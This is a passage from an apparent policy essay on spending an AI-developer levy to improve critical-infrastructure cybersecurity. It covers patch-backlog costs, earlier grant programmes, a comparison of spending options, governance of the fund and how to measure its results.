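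The backlog would be cheap to clear if the right people were available. If each of the 4,866 flaws took 20 hours to check, repair and test, at $100 an hour, the work would cost $9.7 million, less than 2% of what a 0.5% levy would raise in a year. But it would take about 97,000 hours, or 54 engineers working full-time for a year, and they would need to know hundreds of different projects. A fund could pay existing maintainers to give up other work and could also train more people, but training would take time.

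Patching industrial equipment poses a different problem. Operators must test each patch, plan a shutdown and be ready to restore the old software if equipment such as a pump fails. CSIS expects upgrades to old industrial systems to be expensive and to require some custom work. Money can help directly by paying for a spare controller for testing or a replacement for the old one, although suppliers and specialist engineers may be busy.

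CSIS says poorer organisations often lack "money, urgency, and technical expertise". Security specialists quoted in IANS's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026) stress expertise most. One of them, Summer Craze Fowler, doubts that a local water company has anyone who could build the controls needed to use frontier models safely. She proposes subsidised tools and a corps of trained defenders. Money is therefore one of several things these organisations lack, and a fund that grew faster than the supply of skilled people might mostly raise their wages.

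### What earlier grants and spending achieved

Congress created the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program in 2021 with $1 billion over four years. States had to cover 10% of the cost themselves in the first year, rising to 40% in the fourth. They also had to pass at least 80% of the federal money to local governments. If that 80% had been split equally among America's roughly 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships, each would have received an average of about $5,100 a year, which might pay for two-step logins but not a technician's salary.

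The Government Accountability Office found in 2025 that the programme had provided about $172 million to 33 states and territories for 839 projects by August 2024. The projects included hiring contractors, replacing equipment and introducing two-step logins. These are sensible uses of the money, but we can't tell from the number of projects whether attacks became rarer or less damaging.

Research on American health care suggests that the protection organisations get from security spending depends on how they spend the money. *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) found that organisations that invested before a breach had fewer later security failures than those that invested after one. The benefit was smaller when outside pressure had prompted the investment. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst and colleagues, 2017)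 found that buying more security technology did not by itself reduce hospital breaches. The technology worked better in hospitals that made real use of it than in those that adopted it for show.

Neither study was a randomised experiment, and well-run hospitals may invest early and also avoid breaches for other reasons. Still, the results are a reason for caution about grants that pay only for products. A hospital that receives a monitoring system also needs staff to read its alerts at night.

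### What to buy

In *Operation Floodlight*, Thacker proposes that the US government pay researchers who find serious flaws in critical infrastructure, even where the owner has no reward scheme. He suggests $2,000–5,000 for the most serious flaws, and legal protection for researchers who follow strict rules, such as a ban on disrupting industrial equipment. Professional reviewers would check each report and pass it to the owner. Thacker expects identifying the right owner to be much harder than finding the flaw, and suggests rewards for that too.

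Thacker says a pilot could cost $25 million, $100 million or $500 million, but doesn't work out which would be enough. Even the smallest sum would buy 5,000 reports at $5,000 each, slightly more than the number waiting in Anthropic's ledger. His optional grants for repairs would therefore have to be central to the scheme.

The next table compares ways to spend $10 million in a year. Apart from Thacker's reward, the prices are illustrative.

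| Use | What $10 million could buy | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Technicians | 83 at $120,000 each | Skilled people are scarce, and may not accept short contracts |
| Replacing old equipment | 50 projects like the rural utility's | New equipment needs upkeep |
| Shared monitoring and emergency help | Cover for 500 small organisations at $20,000 each | Somebody on site still has to act |
| Maintainers' pay | 100,000 hours at $100 an hour | Few people know the code |
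| AI access | A year's use for 250 organisations at $40,000 each | Recipients need staff who can use it |
| Rewards for finding flaws | 2,000 reports at $5,000 each | Each report adds to the repair queue |

Shared services are probably the best first purchase for small operators, because one skilled team can serve many of them. A regional team could watch 20 utilities' networks and send an engineer when a utility needed a patch. CSIS notes that small businesses already get some of this benefit when they move their data to large cloud providers. Utilities would need separate equipment grants, because a cloud provider cannot replace a pump controller for them.

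AI access should usually come after basic repairs. IANS recommends taking industrial controls off public networks, separating them from office computers and retiring unsupported systems before adding new tools. It suggests that short-staffed operators use AI first to decide which flaws are most urgent. The rural utility could follow the same order, starting with the barrier between its office network and its pumps.

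A fund also has to reserve money for upkeep. Suppose it receives $500 million a year, spends $200,000 on each utility it helps and then pays $20,000 a year for that utility's upkeep. It could help 2,500 utilities in the first year. In the second year, upkeep for those would cost $50 million, leaving enough to help 2,250 more. After five years it would have helped about 10,200 utilities, and upkeep would take about 41% of the sixth year's income.

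### Who should control the money

The law should set out who qualifies and which kinds of work the fund may pay for. An independent board could then choose projects. The board should include people who run small utilities, hospitals and council computer systems, as well as software maintainers and security engineers. None of the 116 organisations that signed the AI industry's open letter in August was a hospital or water utility, according to a specialist quoted by IANS.

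AI developers could advise the fund's board on what their models can do, but should have no vote on grants. As Faivre and Cen point out, the people meant to benefit from a tax are scattered, so developers might influence the spending as well as the tax's design. For example, if a developer persuaded the fund to require "frontier AI monitoring", it might recover much of its levy by selling that monitoring.

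Several rules would make this harder. The fund could specify a result, such as a warning within ten minutes of an intrusion, and let any supplier bid. It could publish the bids and the reasons for each award, and bar board members with a recent financial interest in a bidder. Grants should let recipients change suppliers without losing their funding. The fund could also cap the share of spending that goes to companies paying the levy, but this might exclude the best product.

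An outside body should measure the levy fund's results. CSIS proposes a federally funded research centre that would work with CISA to collect reports of breaches, remove details that identify victims, and publish trends every quarter. Useful measures would include how long recipients take to install urgent patches, how many unsupported controllers they still use, and how many hours of service they lose to attacks. The number of flaws found would be a poor measure because it would reward trivial reports. The fund should also publish how much it has paid out and how much of that went to companies that pay the levy. It should delay publishing details of any site that is still vulnerable.

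If applications exceeded the budget, the fund could choose among equally needy applicants by lottery and compare the winners with the losers. This would give better evidence than the earlier grant programmes have, but only if the groups were large. Suppose 10% of utilities normally suffer a serious attack each year and a grant halves the risk. The fund would need about 430 utilities in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference after a year. If the normal rate were 2%, it would need about 2,300 in each. It would also have to pay the losers to report attacks, or offer them grants later in return for their records.
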